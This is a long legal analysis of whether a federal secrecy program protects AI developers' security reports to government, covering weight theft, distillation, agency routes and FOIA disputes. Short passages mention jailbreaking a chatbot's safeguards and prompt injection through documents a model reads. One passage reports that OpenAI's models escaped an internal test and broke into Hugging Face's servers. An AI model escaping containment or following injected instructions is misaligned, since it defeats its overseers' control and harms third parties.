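CIRCIA's limit also has exceptions. A regulator that accepts reports to CISA in place of its own required reports may use them against the company. If a company fails to report and CISA has to issue a subpoena, CISA can pass the answers to a regulator or prosecutor.

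### CIRCIA and the submitter's drafts

CIRCIA deals more clearly than the CII Act with the copies that a company keeps. It bars anyone from obtaining a CIRCIA report in discovery or using it as evidence in any court or regulatory proceeding. The same bar covers drafts and other records that the company created "for the sole purpose" of making the report. CIRCIA does not protect the company's other files from discovery.

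A court could make the same distinction under the CII Act, and a company could cite CIRCIA as evidence that the distinction is workable. Its opponent could reply that Congress explicitly protected drafts in 2022 but not in 2002. That difference probably doesn't settle the question, because a law passed 20 years later is weak evidence of what the earlier Congress meant.

CIRCIA also addresses the complaint that companies got little in return for their reports. CISA must review each incident report immediately and, where it can, quickly share anonymized threat indicators and defensive measures. The CII Act permits warnings but imposes no comparable duty.

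The mandatory system has not started, however. CISA missed its October 2025 deadline for the final rule, and the White House has been reviewing the rule since 1 October 2026, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026). Once the rule takes effect, the PCII program will probably lose some potential submissions, because a company can't use the program to satisfy a reporting duty. The company could still voluntarily submit an audit it commissioned after the incident.

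### The 2015 act lapses

Congress set the 2015 act to expire after ten years, and it lapsed on 30 September 2025 during a dispute over government funding. The bill that ended the shutdown revived it on 12 November, but only until 30 January 2026. It lapsed again until 3 February, when President Trump signed an extension to 30 September. A stopgap funding bill has since extended it to 11 December 2026 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*).

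The act has wide support, but Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible for it, has blocked a long renewal. He wants the renewal to ban federal officials from pressuring social media companies to restrict speech. *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026) reports that the House's annual defense bill would renew the act for ten years and the Senate's version would not. On 1 November, 35 business groups asked the negotiators to keep the House provision. The law will lapse a third time unless Congress acts within days.

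Information that a company shared before a lapse remains protected, but it is less clear whether information shared during a lapse is. Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026) describes the February extension as retroactive to September 2025. But Bureaucracy Times, citing CISA's guidance, reports that the protections were absent from 1 October to 12 November and from 31 January to 3 February. During the shutdown, Senator Gary Peters introduced a separate bill to protect sharing retroactively, which suggests that he did not expect an ordinary extension to do so. A company that shared data in October 2025 would be unwise to rely on the act's protections.

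### Did companies turn to the PCII program?

There is little sign that lawyers or CISA treated the program as a substitute during the lapse. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) advised companies to look for exceptions in privacy laws, remove personal data and consider suspending any sharing that might be illegal. Mayer Brown's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Lapses* (2025) referred companies to older government statements on antitrust and on the privacy of stored communications. Wiley Rein's *Expiration of Critical Cyber Information Sharing Law Creates Confusion* (2025) discussed wiretapping, privacy, antitrust and disclosure. None of these alerts mentions PCII. Goodwin (2025) came closest by suggesting that companies in high-security or regulated industries consider "alternative legal pathways," such as FOIA exemptions.

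CISA's main practical step was to keep Automated Indicator Sharing running, as Bloomberg Government's *Federal Cyber Tip-Sharing Platform to Stay Online if Law Lapses* (2025) reported. CISA and the Justice Department had already explained in joint guidance before the lapse that companies could also use the PCII program, but that advice is in the last of 25 answers at the end of a 42-page document.

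The lawyers' silence is understandable, because the program doesn't address most of the risks they discussed. The CII Act doesn't override privacy or wiretapping laws, authorize a company to monitor its network, or protect companies that exchange data with each other. The program also suits single documents much better than a constant stream of internet addresses. Even if the program manager made threat indicators a categorical inclusion, each submission would need an express statement.

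The program could have done more for a company that had one detailed report to give the government. A former senior CISA official told MeriTalk that companies with new incidents would have to consult their lawyers about the risks of FOIA and law enforcement involvement before sharing. The CII Act removes most of the FOIA risk but not the law enforcement risk, because it has an exception for criminal cases. Its limits on regulators and its protection of legal privilege resemble those of the 2015 act. For a single detailed report, the program is a reasonable substitute for the 2015 act if the information meets the definition of CII and the company doesn't need immunity for sharing it.

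It is also unclear how badly companies needed a substitute. In *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (Roll Call, 2026), Michael Daniel, who heads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share threat data, said he had not seen "too much change" in sharing without a long-term renewal. He thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new organizations from starting to share. The alliance's members had already committed to sharing, so they may be a poor guide to companies that hesitate. FDD (2026) notes that some companies would not say whether they would continue sharing.

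The CII Act has no expiry date, which matters most to a company that plans to share information with the government for years. A developer that intends to submit a security assessment every year can expect the same statute to apply to each one. Under the 2015 act, its lawyers would have to check whether the law was in force on the day of each submission.

### AI and the definitions of 2015

The Congressional Research Service points out that the 2015 act does not specifically address AI. According to Bureaucracy Times, GAO reported in November 2026 that experts worry that uncertainty about liability makes companies reluctant to share information about AI tools. GAO added that the law's age makes it difficult to report AI-specific threats.

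The existing definitions probably cover the theft of model weights through a break-in. DHS and DOJ's examples of protected information include what an intruder took, how they took it and how they got past the network's defenses. An unexploited weakness would also qualify as a security vulnerability.

Distillation attacks are harder to fit within the act's definitions. In these attacks, a competitor trains its own model on the answers of a stronger one, sometimes by sending it huge numbers of questions through ordinary accounts. The definition of a cybersecurity threat excludes conduct that "solely involves a violation of a consumer term of service," which may describe some of these campaigns. Daniel thought there was a good argument that the definitions already cover much of what AI requires, but he wanted Congress to add distillation attacks explicitly.

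## Whether AI security information meets the definition

A developer that wants to use the PCII program has to show that its information is CII. Take a company that sells access to an AI model to banks, hospitals and federal agencies, and keeps a stronger model for its own research. It might consider six submissions:

| Possible submission | Does it qualify? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| A flaw its model found in someone else's software | Clearly, if critical infrastructure runs the software | It is a weakness in that infrastructure |
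| An audit of who can copy its weights | Arguably | It is a security audit, but the system holding the weights may not count |
| A report of an attempted theft of weights | Arguably | The attempt counts, but again the system may not |
| A flaw that lets users defeat a model's safeguards | Arguably if an infrastructure operator relies on the model; hardly for a public chatbot | A chatbot that gives a forbidden answer is still running |
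| Results of dangerous-capability tests | Hardly, with an exception for some cyber tests | They describe what the model could do to others |
| The weights themselves | Hardly | They are the thing the company is securing, not information about its security |

No court appears to have applied the definition to an AI developer, so these answers rest on the wording.

### Stolen weights still work for their owner

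CII must concern the security of critical infrastructure or a protected system, and infrastructure is critical only if its "incapacity or destruction" would be debilitating for the country. That phrase suits a power station, which stops supplying electricity if saboteurs disable it. It fits the theft of a model's weights less well. Copying the weights does harm by giving someone else the model, but the originals stay in place and the developer's customers may notice nothing.

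A skeptic could conclude that information about securing model weights is about protecting a trade secret. The theft of a jet engine design might badly hurt the United States, but it would not ground any airplanes, and the harm would not make the design a piece of infrastructure.

The words "incapacity or destruction" in the definition of critical infrastructure determine which systems are vital enough to count. They don't limit what a company can report about those systems. The definition of CII in the Code of Federal Regulations covers "interference with, attack on, compromise of, or incapacitation of" a system, and it mentions "unauthorized access" to communications and data transmission systems. These other terms would be redundant if only incapacitation counted.

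A bank's payment system, for example, is critical because the economy would suffer if payments stopped. If an intruder copies customer records from that system and payments continue, the bank's report of the break-in is still CII, because the intruder compromised a critical system. A report of stolen model weights is CII for the same reason, provided that the system they were on is critical.

The developer is worried about theft, but it therefore has to explain what would happen if the system that holds the weights stopped working. For the model that banks and hospitals use, it can argue that the definition applies. For the unreleased research model, an outage would delay the company's own work and do little harm to anyone else. The definition fits the research model worst even though its theft could matter most, since it is the stronger model and probably the one a foreign government would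 most like to steal.

The developer could instead argue from what a thief might do with the model. *The Invisible Backbone*, an August 2026 report from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, notes that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities. A thief could use such a model to look for ways into power grids and banks, so the model's security has some bearing on theirs. But the same argument would make a report on the security of almost any weapon CII.

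The definition of a protected system does little to support this argument. A literal reading of "directly or indirectly affects the viability" of a facility would include an attacker's malware, so a court would more likely take the phrase to mean systems that the facility depends on.

### Data centers and customers that depend on the model

The data center where the model weights are stored is the easiest part of a developer's operation to bring within the definition. Mercatus Center's *Critical Risks*, a policy brief from early 2024, places data centers in the information technology sector. The American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) warns that disruptions in data centers that run AI systems could trigger cascading failures in other critical systems. CyberScoop's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* reports that Iranian drones recently attacked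 Amazon data centers abroad, and lists this among attacks that disrupted important internet services.

These warnings are about outages, but a data center is critical because of the harm an outage could cause. An audit showing that an intruder could reach the weights through the center's network should therefore qualify fairly easily. A list of employees allowed to download the weights is a harder case, because it concerns one tenant's files and may reveal nothing about the center's own defenses. Not every data center is vital, either, since operators can often move work elsewhere.

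The developer can also argue that its servers are a protected system because its customers depend on them. If a hospital could not operate safely without the model, the servers would indirectly affect the hospital's viability, so they would not have to be critical infrastructure themselves. The definition of a protected system also expressly includes software and "information or data in transmission or storage," which describes a model's weights quite well.

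It is less clear how far infrastructure operators depend on frontier models. Americans for Responsible Innovation cites a 2024 survey in which 64 percent of federal employees used AI applications at least several times a week. Frequent use doesn't establish dependence, because an official who drafts letters with a chatbot can also draft them without one. The group also mentions that banks have used AI to detect fraud for over a decade, but systems that old can't have relied on a present-day developer's model weights. Its military examples are stronger, particularly the use of AI tools for real-time targeting in Iran. But the definition requires a debilitating impact if the tool fails, and a customer that can quickly switch to another developer's model may not suffer one.

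The case has become stronger over time, though. In early 2024 the Mercatus Center wrote that water, power and pipeline systems did not widely use AI. By December 2026, *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky 2026) described AI as "rapidly becoming integral to the core functioning of U.S. critical infrastructure."

A developer would still have to make the case for particular customers, which it could do in the submission by naming the operators that rely on the model and explaining what would stop if the model failed. This explanation could become PCII along with the audit because it puts the CII in context.

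### Flaws in other companies' software

If the developer's model finds a flaw in a controller that water utilities use to run their pumps, a report on the flaw clearly meets the definition, because it describes how well the utilities could resist an attack. The developer doesn't have to be critical infrastructure itself, since the definition depends on the subject of the information and not on who submits it. A developer that made the discovery itself should also meet CISA's condition that a submitter own the information.

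A flaw in a common operating system would probably qualify because power companies and banks run it, while a flaw in a video game would not. The developer should name some of the affected systems so the reviewer doesn't have to identify them. The developer should also submit the report before the software's maker publishes the flaw, because a judge may not accept that a published flaw is still non-public, despite the rule's narrow definition of the public domain.

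### Audits and attempted thefts

An audit of who can copy a model's weights is the kind of information the definition covers, so the only doubt is whether the system that holds the weights counts as critical infrastructure or a protected system. The developer can reasonably argue that it does for the model its customers use. The argument is weak for a research model, unless the two models share an important component. For example, if the same login system controls access to both, a vulnerability in it endangers the service that customers depend on.

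The same reasoning applies to a report of a failed theft, because the definition covers "actual, potential, or threatened" compromise.

How someone obtains the model could matter more. A network break-in most clearly meets the definition, and an employee who copies the weights onto a drive has probably also broken the law and compromised the system. It is less clear that distilling a model from its answers qualifies. The CII Act's definition covers "similar conduct" that harms interstate commerce and lacks the 2015 sharing act's exclusion for breaches of consumer terms of service, so its wording fits distillation better than the 2015 act's does. But a competitor who distills a model has only asked questions and received answers, and a judge may well doubt that this compromises or interferes with anything.

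### Safeguards, capability tests and the weights

If a user tricks a public chatbot into explaining how to make a poison, the user has defeated the developer's safeguards, but no infrastructure has failed and the chatbot still works. The flaw is more serious if a power company lets the same model reconfigure its equipment, because an attacker who hides instructions in a document the model reads might then take control of part of the company's system. A report on that danger has a good chance of qualifying. The same model often runs both products, so the developer's best approach is to describe the flaw as it affects the power company.

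Most tests for dangerous capabilities do not concern the security of critical infrastructure. A developer might test whether its model could help a novice produce a pathogen. The result bears on public health, but the act covers threats to public health only when they come from an attack on critical infrastructure or protected systems, or from similar conduct against them. Some cyber tests come closer to meeting the definition. If the developer has its model attack a replica of a grid operator's control system, the results show how well that kind of system resists attack, and a vulnerability assessment of critical infrastructure is CII.

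A developer would probably do better to submit the cyber results separately. Even if the program office validated both together, a judge could later decide that the biology chapter was not needed to explain the cyber chapter.

The weights are the least likely to meet the definition. They are secret and valuable, and as stored data they may be part of a protected system, but the act protects information about the security of such a system. A bank vault's floor plan is that kind of information, unlike the money inside. A small sample of the weights might qualify if officials needed it to recognize a stolen copy. Sending the full set would also create another copy that could be stolen.

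### No designated sector is necessary

AI is not among the 16 official critical infrastructure sectors, but this does not rule out any of the six submissions, because the definitions of CII, critical infrastructure and protected system do not mention sectors. The list of sectors comes from a 2013 presidential directive, as the Mercatus Center explains, while the definition of critical infrastructure comes from a 2001 statute.

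Belonging to a sector does not prove that a company meets the definition either. The Mercatus Center complains that the sectors are so broad that CISA's profile of the chemical sector includes cosmetics and perfumes, and that commercial facilities include casinos. Losing a perfume factory would not debilitate the country. Still, a reviewer at the program office may more readily accept a submission from a familiar sector, and an AI developer can plausibly claim to belong to the information technology sector.

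### The 2026 debate over designating AI

Americans for Responsible Innovation wants the president to make AI a sector of its own. Its August report applies four criteria that CISA proposed in 2021:

- The sector's assets provide common functions to the economy, government or society.
- Disruption would have debilitating effects.
- Existing regulation and policy do not adequately manage the risks.
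- The sector would benefit from the coordination that designation brings.

The group's proposed sector covers AI models, data centers, specialized chips and the platforms that deliver AI services, and explicitly includes model weights. The report recommends that CISA lead the sector's cybersecurity work and that Congress let the executive branch set minimum security standards. Its case for coordination is persuasive, since a flaw in one widely used model can affect many industries at once. Its evidence on debilitating effects has the same gap, because it shows that industries use AI but not that they depend on it.

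Matt Hayden, a former assistant secretary of homeland security, told CyberScoop that at least frontier models will one day count as critical infrastructure, either in a new sector or in an existing one such as information technology. But he expected a fight over which agency would lead, and noted that the space and cloud computing industries have also sought designation. Bob Kolasky, who used to run CISA's National Risk Management Center and co-wrote *Load-Bearing*, also expects the government to designate companies like OpenAI and Anthropic eventually. He was wary of simply adding another sector, because the existing 16 are "all over the place in terms of how they're functioning."

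Critics see the campaign as a way for AI companies to gain influence over law enforcement. *AI Seeks Government-Sanctioned Spying on Dissenters* (Boguslaw, 2026), an article in The American Prospect, cites unnamed sources who say designation would largely serve to increase surveillance of people who criticize AI. Boguslaw allows that recent outages in aviation and banking, reportedly caused by hasty patches for flaws that AI had found, might seem to support stronger protection for data centers. In another Prospect article, he describes how Anthropic's security staff monitor protests and activists. He argues that designation would give the leading developers more access to government intelligence and more say in what agencies treat as a threat.

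The monitoring he describes began without any designation, so it is weak evidence of what designation would add. His concern is somewhat relevant to the PCII program. A developer could submit its file on a planned protest at a data center, and if the program office accepted it, the people named in the file could not obtain it under FOIA. A peaceful protest should not qualify, because it is not similar to a physical or computer-based attack. But the developer might describe the protest differently, and the office would have to decide from the developer's account. A data center operator could already try this.

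The Trump administration has not designated AI as a sector and seems to be losing interest in sectors generally. According to GovCIO Media's *CISA is Evolving How it Defines Critical Infrastructure*, CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, told a conference that AI is "generated and derived from" what critical infrastructure provides. "The things that go into AI and make it work are probably critical," he said, giving communications and data centers as examples. His remarks weaken a developer's argument if it depends on the model itself, but support it if it depends on the data center where the model runs.

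Andersen wants CISA to focus on the systems that adversaries are most likely to attack. In November he said that CISA had picked about 100 companies for talks on hardening their systems. *How CISA is prioritizing companies for talks about security improvements* (Starks, 2026) explains that the agency compared a list of companies that provide vital functions with five to six years of intelligence about what adversaries wanted. A leading AI developer might feature prominently in that intelligence whatever its sector, but Andersen's example was a port.

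CISA has worked with AI developers without waiting for a designation. In February CyberScoop reported that CISA was planning an information sharing and analysis center for AI. In October CISA and the National Security Agency published voluntary advice to frontier developers on securing the closed environments in which they test models (Johnson, 2026, *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*). Homeland Security's ANCHOR-CI program, introduced in July, also lets CISA's director add individual companies to existing sectors, according to Hayden. If the government does include a company like Anthropic, adding it to an existing sector looks like the easier way.

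### What designation would change for PCII

Designation would not amend the CII Act, so a developer's information would still have to concern a system that meets the statutory test. The benefits CyberScoop lists, such as free incident response and threat intelligence, are separate from PCII protections.

A presidential declaration that model weights belong to a critical sector would help most with the audit and the report of an attempted theft. The program office would then find it awkward to reply that the servers holding the weights were not important enough. A judge might also find the declaration persuasive but would not have to follow it. Adding one developer to the information technology sector would probably have a similar effect, but only for that company.

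The program manager could go further and make information about the security of model weights a categorical inclusion. The rule doesn't require a designated sector for this, so the manager could do it now if satisfied that the information is CII.

A government decision to treat AI as vital would make less difference to the other submissions. A flaw in a water utility's controller already qualifies. Biology test results and model weights would still not be information about the security of a system.

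Designation could also take some reports out of the program. CIRCIA, the 2022 law on mandatory incident reports, applies to companies in the sectors that the 2013 directive defines. It is uncertain whether that wording would include a new AI sector, but the law would more easily apply to a developer that CISA added to the information technology sector. If CISA's final rule covered that developer, the developer might have to report a successful theft of its weights under CIRCIA instead of through the program.

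## Whether the program reaches the agencies AI companies deal with

The CII Act protects a report only if a company submits it to the Department of Homeland Security for that department's use. AI developers mostly deal with other parts of the government. The Commerce Department tests their models, the Treasury leads a clearinghouse for software flaws that AI discovers, and the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are good enough at hacking to need early review. If someone stole a model, the developer would probably call the FBI.

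| Route | Does the CII Act protect a report sent this way? | Known confidentiality terms |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI testing agreements (Commerce) | No | Few are public |
| Pre-release framework (several agencies) | Only if the information also goes to the PCII program | The president's order calls for nondisclosure terms, but the terms are secret |
| Gold Eagle clearinghouse (Treasury, CISA and the Pentagon) | Only if the information also goes to the PCII program | The 2015 sharing act, and possibly participation contracts |
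| NSA | No | Classification and the NSA's own secrecy statute |
| FBI | No | FOIA's exemption for law enforcement records |

### CAISI's testing agreements

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests frontier models for the department. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes earlier agreements that gave NIST access to major new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before and after release. The agreements did not include every frontier developer or provide for public transparency about the tests.

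The CII Act does not protect what a developer tells CAISI directly, because CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which is not a covered agency. An agency cannot exempt a record from FOIA by contract, so a confidentiality clause would mainly help by supporting a claim under Exemption 4, as evidence that the government had assured the company that it would keep the information private.

Some agreements may provide stronger protection. Federal laboratories often work with companies under cooperative research and development agreements, and the Stevenson-Wydler Technology Innovation Act forbids the laboratories to disclose confidential commercial information they obtain from companies under these agreements. If CAISI's agreement with a developer takes this form, the developer already has much of the FOIA protection that the CII Act would give it, but not the CII Act's limit on civil suits.

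### The pre-release framework

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June 2026. The order directed the Treasury, the Pentagon and Homeland Security to design a voluntary framework for reviewing advanced models before release. Commerce has only a consulting role, through NIST.

The director of the NSA decides whether a model is a "covered frontier model," using classified tests of its cyber capabilities. The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" receive the model. The developer also helps the government choose those partners.

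Not everything a developer provides under the framework is a submission to Homeland Security, even though the department helped design it. Access to a model is not information about infrastructure security. But the Congressional Research Service expects developers to also face more probing questions about model architecture, training data and the results of simulated attacks. If officials ask how a developer protects its weights, the answer might qualify as CII, but the developer would have to send it to the PCII program with an express statement to have it protected.

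Under the order, access should be subject to "appropriate" confidentiality, cybersecurity and nondisclosure requirements, which the framework is to specify. Fortune (2026) reported that the administration did not plan to publish the framework. According to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), only companies in the process would receive the details. A developer outside the process therefore cannot compare the framework's confidentiality terms with those of the CII Act before deciding whether to join.

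Withholding information from the public also does little to stop intruders. The Congressional Research Service warns that collecting sensitive model details in federal systems could make those systems a target.

### Gold Eagle

The same order required the Treasury to form a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, in consultation with the NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director. The White House announced the clearinghouse, called Gold Eagle, on 14 July. According to Wiley Rein's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), the Treasury, CISA and the Pentagon manage it together. Gold Eagle checks reports of flaws found by AI, removes duplicates and helps get fixes to software makers and infrastructure operators. It discloses the flaws through VINCE, a platform at Carnegie Mellon University that CISA already used for this purpose.

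A report sent through Gold Eagle about a flaw in a water utility's controller does not automatically qualify for protection, even though the flaw is CII and CISA is part of Homeland Security. DHS's rule requires the report to reach the PCII program office or one of its designees, so sending it to another part of CISA is not enough. The developer would have to ask whether anyone who receives reports for Gold Eagle is a designee, or file separately with the program.

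The PCII program is also poorly suited to this work because it limits access to government employees and contractors, while Gold Eagle needs to tell software makers about flaws in their products. The developer can consent to disclosure or tell the software maker directly, but the 2015 sharing act is usually the better choice for a plain description of a flaw. The PCII program suits a longer companion document, such as an analysis of which utilities use the controller and what would happen if an attacker disabled it.

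Wiley Rein advises companies to look first to the 2015 act, and then to participation contracts or administration policies if the act lapses or does not fully cover what they do. At the launch of Gold Eagle, a senior official said that without renewal of the act, "this effort is fundamentally challenged." Therefore, even though the CII Act has no expiry date, the government does not seem to have planned to use it as a substitute.

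### The NSA and the FBI

The NSA is probably best placed to help a developer that fears a foreign intelligence service. NSPM-11, a presidential memorandum of 5 June, directs several national security officials to work with industry on securing data centers and advanced AI. They include the NSA's director, acting through the agency's AI Security Center. The Congressional Research Service notes that the work could include sharing information, joint testing and technical support.

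A report that goes straight to the NSA has no protection under the CII Act. That may matter little under FOIA, because the National Security Agency Act of 1959 already lets the agency withhold information about its activities, and the agency can classify some of what it receives. Neither the 1959 Act nor classification is designed to stop a plaintiff from using the developer's report if the plaintiff obtains it some other way.

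The CII Act also does not cover a developer's report of a theft to the FBI. FOIA exempts law enforcement records if their release would, for example, interfere with an investigation or reveal a confidential source. That protection may weaken once the case ends, and a prosecution could reveal the developer's security failures at trial. Filing with the PCII program first would not prevent disclosure at trial, since the CII Act lets officials use protected information to prosecute crimes.

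### Filing with CISA first

A developer can work around the CII Act's limits today by sending its report to the PCII program and asking CISA to share it with CAISI or the NSA. The act's restrictions still apply once the other agency has the report. The NSA received PCII this way in 2005.

The developer should give CISA a real reason to read the report, because section 673(a)(1) protects information that a company submits "for use by that agency." If the cover letter says only that the report is for CAISI, a judge could conclude that it was never meant for Homeland Security's use. The developer would be safer asking CISA to check whether other developers have seen the same intruder and to share the report with CAISI as part of that work. That request should suffice because the act's list of purposes is broad.

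The developer also gives up control over when the report is shared. CISA decides whether to share it, and only officials with access to PCII may read it. If the developer emails a copy directly to CAISI, the CII Act probably does not protect that copy. A FOIA requester could ask Commerce for it, and Commerce would have to rely on Exemption 4 or another exemption to withhold it.

CAISI would also be limited in how it could use the report. It could study a weakness to help protect critical infrastructure, but using the report to judge the developer's products in general might fall outside the purposes of the act. NIST also writes voluntary technical standards. DHS has told officials that they may not use PCII for rule-making, but a voluntary standard is not a rule, so it is unclear whether a protected report could inform one.

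These limits could benefit the developer. Commerce also contains the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces export controls. If CAISI received an audit as PCII, it could not simply pass it to BIS for an unrelated regulatory case. If CAISI received the same audit under a testing agreement, the developer's protection would depend on what the agreement said about sharing within the department.

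### Designees at CAISI or the Treasury

The PCII program manager could authorize employees at CAISI or the Treasury as designees, who may receive submissions for the program office. A developer could then hand its report to the people it already works with, and protection would start immediately under DHS's rule.

Filing with a designee at CAISI would be more convenient than filing with CISA, but legally riskier. The statute requires a company to submit its information to "a covered Federal agency for use by that agency," and the designee works for Commerce, not DHS. DHS can answer that the designee only accepts the report on the program office's behalf and forwards it. Section 673(e) gives DHS some support, since it requires the department to write procedures for the receipt of CII by "Federal agencies," in the plural.

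The mailbox argument is convincing if the designee forwards a report that Homeland Security will use, but much less so if CAISI asked for the report, reads it first and uses it for its own tests, while CISA only files a copy. In that case, the developer has in substance submitted the information to Commerce for Commerce's use.

The act's history makes this problem worse. In 2002 the House rejected Representative Davis's amendment, which would have let DHS add other agencies to the definition. An opponent could argue that DHS used the designee rule to give itself much of the power the House had refused it. DHS could reply that the amendment would have let other agencies receive CII for their own purposes, whereas a designee only forwards it. Since *Loper Bright*, a judge would not have to accept that reply merely because it was reasonable.

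If the judge ruled against DHS, the report would lose all six of the act's protections, including the FOIA exemption. So a cautious developer that used a designee would also send the report directly to the program office the same day, which would remove most of the convenience of using a designee.

### A categorical inclusion

The program manager could declare weight-security information a categorical inclusion, so that a report would count as validated on receipt. This would make the result more predictable for developers and might let CAISI or the NSA read a report sooner.

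A categorical inclusion would not make Commerce a covered agency, however, and it cannot turn information outside the statute's definition into CII. A category that covered every developer's weights would be open to challenge, because an audit of an unreleased research model may not be CII. The program manager could reduce this risk by limiting the category to systems that infrastructure operators rely on, but that would exclude those research models.

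If CAISI also had designees, a report could become PCII as soon as a developer gave it to a CAISI employee, before anyone at Homeland Security had seen it. This would be the fastest arrangement the present rule allows, but also the one that fits the statute least well.

### Changing "covered Federal agency"

Congress could solve the recipient problem by adding another agency to the definition of "covered Federal agency." The choice of agency would matter because the act defines "voluntary" by whether "such agency" has used its legal authority to compel the information. If Congress added the whole Commerce Department, an order from BIS could make a submission to CAISI involuntary. That risk would be lower if Congress added only NIST, which has little power to compel companies.

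An amendment would also need to assign responsibility for validation and storage. The simplest arrangement would keep Homeland Security's program office in charge of both and let CAISI receive and use reports in its own right. Congress could settle the status of model weights in the same bill by stating that the systems holding them are protected systems. Otherwise, a developer's audit might not qualify as CII even if the developer sent it to the right agency.

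In 2002, Representative Rosa DeLauro objected that adding agencies would make a bad idea worse. Her objection would be stronger against a secrecy law for AI developers' reports to Commerce, because the department tests AI models, promotes the industry and restricts its exports. Such a law could hide information the public needs to judge how the department uses those powers.

### When the government has leverage

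On 12 June 2026, ten days after the president signed the order, BIS gave Anthropic ninety minutes to comply with a directive. As a result, Anthropic suspended worldwide access to two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), filed in the nonprofit's suit for records about the government's AI programs, says BIS relied on an export-control power it had never used to control access to a model. At first, Anthropic could restore Mythos 5 only to partners the government had chosen. BIS lifted the controls on 30 June.

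At about the same time, OpenAI agreed to limit its forthcoming models to government-vetted partners. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026) says the company did so at the government's request, without any public order. A developer that saw this may not feel free to refuse when officials ask about its security.

Under the CII Act, however, a submission is involuntary only if Homeland Security legally compels it. If Commerce hints that it will restrict a developer's model, and the developer sends CISA a security audit hoping to ease concerns, the submission still counts as voluntary. A subpoena from CISA would make it involuntary, but informal pressure from CISA officials probably would not.

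This favors the developer, which keeps its protection even if the government frightened it into cooperating. It also makes the word "voluntary" in a PCII file poor evidence that the developer had a free choice.

The act's exclusion for information from licensing and regulatory proceedings poses the greater danger. If BIS restricts a model and the developer gives it a plan for protecting the weights to get the restriction lifted, the plan looks much like the basis for a licensing decision. DHS's narrow reading of the exclusion would still let the developer submit the plan to the PCII program, but a court could reject that reading and remove every protection. Writing a separate report for CISA would reduce the risk, but a judge might still deny protection to facts that appear in both documents.

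The pre-release framework is easier to defend. Section 3(c) of the order says that nothing in the section authorizes mandatory licensing or preclearance, so a developer could argue that it gave its answers outside any licensing decision. But Protect Democracy calls the government's AI programs a "secret de facto regulatory regime." If a judge agreed and treated the review as a regulatory proceeding, developers could lose the CII Act's protection for what they submitted.

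### When a state requires a similar report

State law can compel a developer to disclose some of the same facts. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, for example, requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Such incidents include a theft of model weights that results in death or injury. The law also requires large developers to publish a framework that covers how they protect unreleased weights.

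California's reporting requirement does not make a submission to Homeland Security involuntary either. A developer could file the state report and send CISA a fuller account of the same theft. The CII Act would protect the account sent to CISA but not the state report, because California would have received that report from the developer rather than through the federal program. California's law separately exempts incident reports from public records requests.

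Because the framework is already public, the developer could not turn it into PCII by submitting it. A detailed audit showing that the developer had failed to follow the framework could still qualify as PCII. California could not use the PCII copy of that audit to penalize the developer, but it could use its own powers to demand the developer's records.

### Have AI companies used the program?

No AI developer appears to have said publicly that it has submitted information to the PCII program. This is weak evidence that none has, because the act keeps submitters' identities secret and a developer would have little reason to publicize a report about its own weaknesses.

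There also seems to be no published proposal for AI developers to use the program for weight-security information. This absence is more telling, because people usually publish policy proposals. Executive Order 14409 does not mention the CII Act, and neither does Wiley Rein's alert on Gold Eagle, although the alert is about how companies can protect what they share. DHS and the Justice Department do recommend the program in their general guidance on cyber threats. AI developers may have rejected the program, but it seems at least as likely that few have considered it.

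### Protect Democracy's case against secrecy

On 7 August 2026, Protect Democracy sent FOIA requests about the framework and Gold Eagle to the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House science office, the Treasury and BIS. On 1 September it sued all four, but not CISA, in the federal trial court in Washington.

Protect Democracy argues that Congress cannot oversee rules it has not seen and that companies left out of the process cannot find out why. Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, adds that the public should not assume the administration is acting in good faith, because it has used its regulatory power to play companies off against each other and has retaliated against AI companies. Semafor reported that more than two dozen organizations from the left and right had signed a letter asking the White House to publish the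 framework.

The complaint also argues that publicity makes AI safer. In July, OpenAI's models escaped from an internal test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 26 August OpenAI published a 37-page technical report on the incident. The same day, the research groups METR and Redwood Research published an independent analysis based on about 1,300 transcripts of the AI agents involved. Other developers could learn from both reports, which they could not have done if OpenAI had described the incident only to the government.

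That is a good argument for publishing an account of an incident after the immediate danger has passed. It is weaker for an unfixed hole in a developer's defenses, because an attacker could use the account. The CII Act would not have stopped OpenAI from publishing its report, but a protected channel to the government could make it easier for a less forthcoming company to tell only officials.

Protect Democracy wants the framework's text, the terms of participation in Gold Eagle, the documents identifying trusted partners and the legal authority for both programs. It is not asking for developers' security audits, and it says it does not want classified information. Congress could accept its argument in full and still protect reports about weaknesses in the security of model weights, as long as the law kept the government's own rules and decisions open.

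The government's reply shows how hard that line may be to hold. On 30 October it withheld everything it had found, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). The 30 records came to 60 pages:

- **The framework:** a seven-page document dated 31 July, which the government withheld under Exemption 3 and under FOIA's exemptions for classified information (Exemption 1) and internal deliberations or legal advice (Exemption 5).
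- **A draft executive order:** seven pages from May that discuss legal authority, withheld under Exemption 5.
- **Messages to AI companies:** 28 records that identify trusted partners, withheld under Exemptions 1, 3 and 4.

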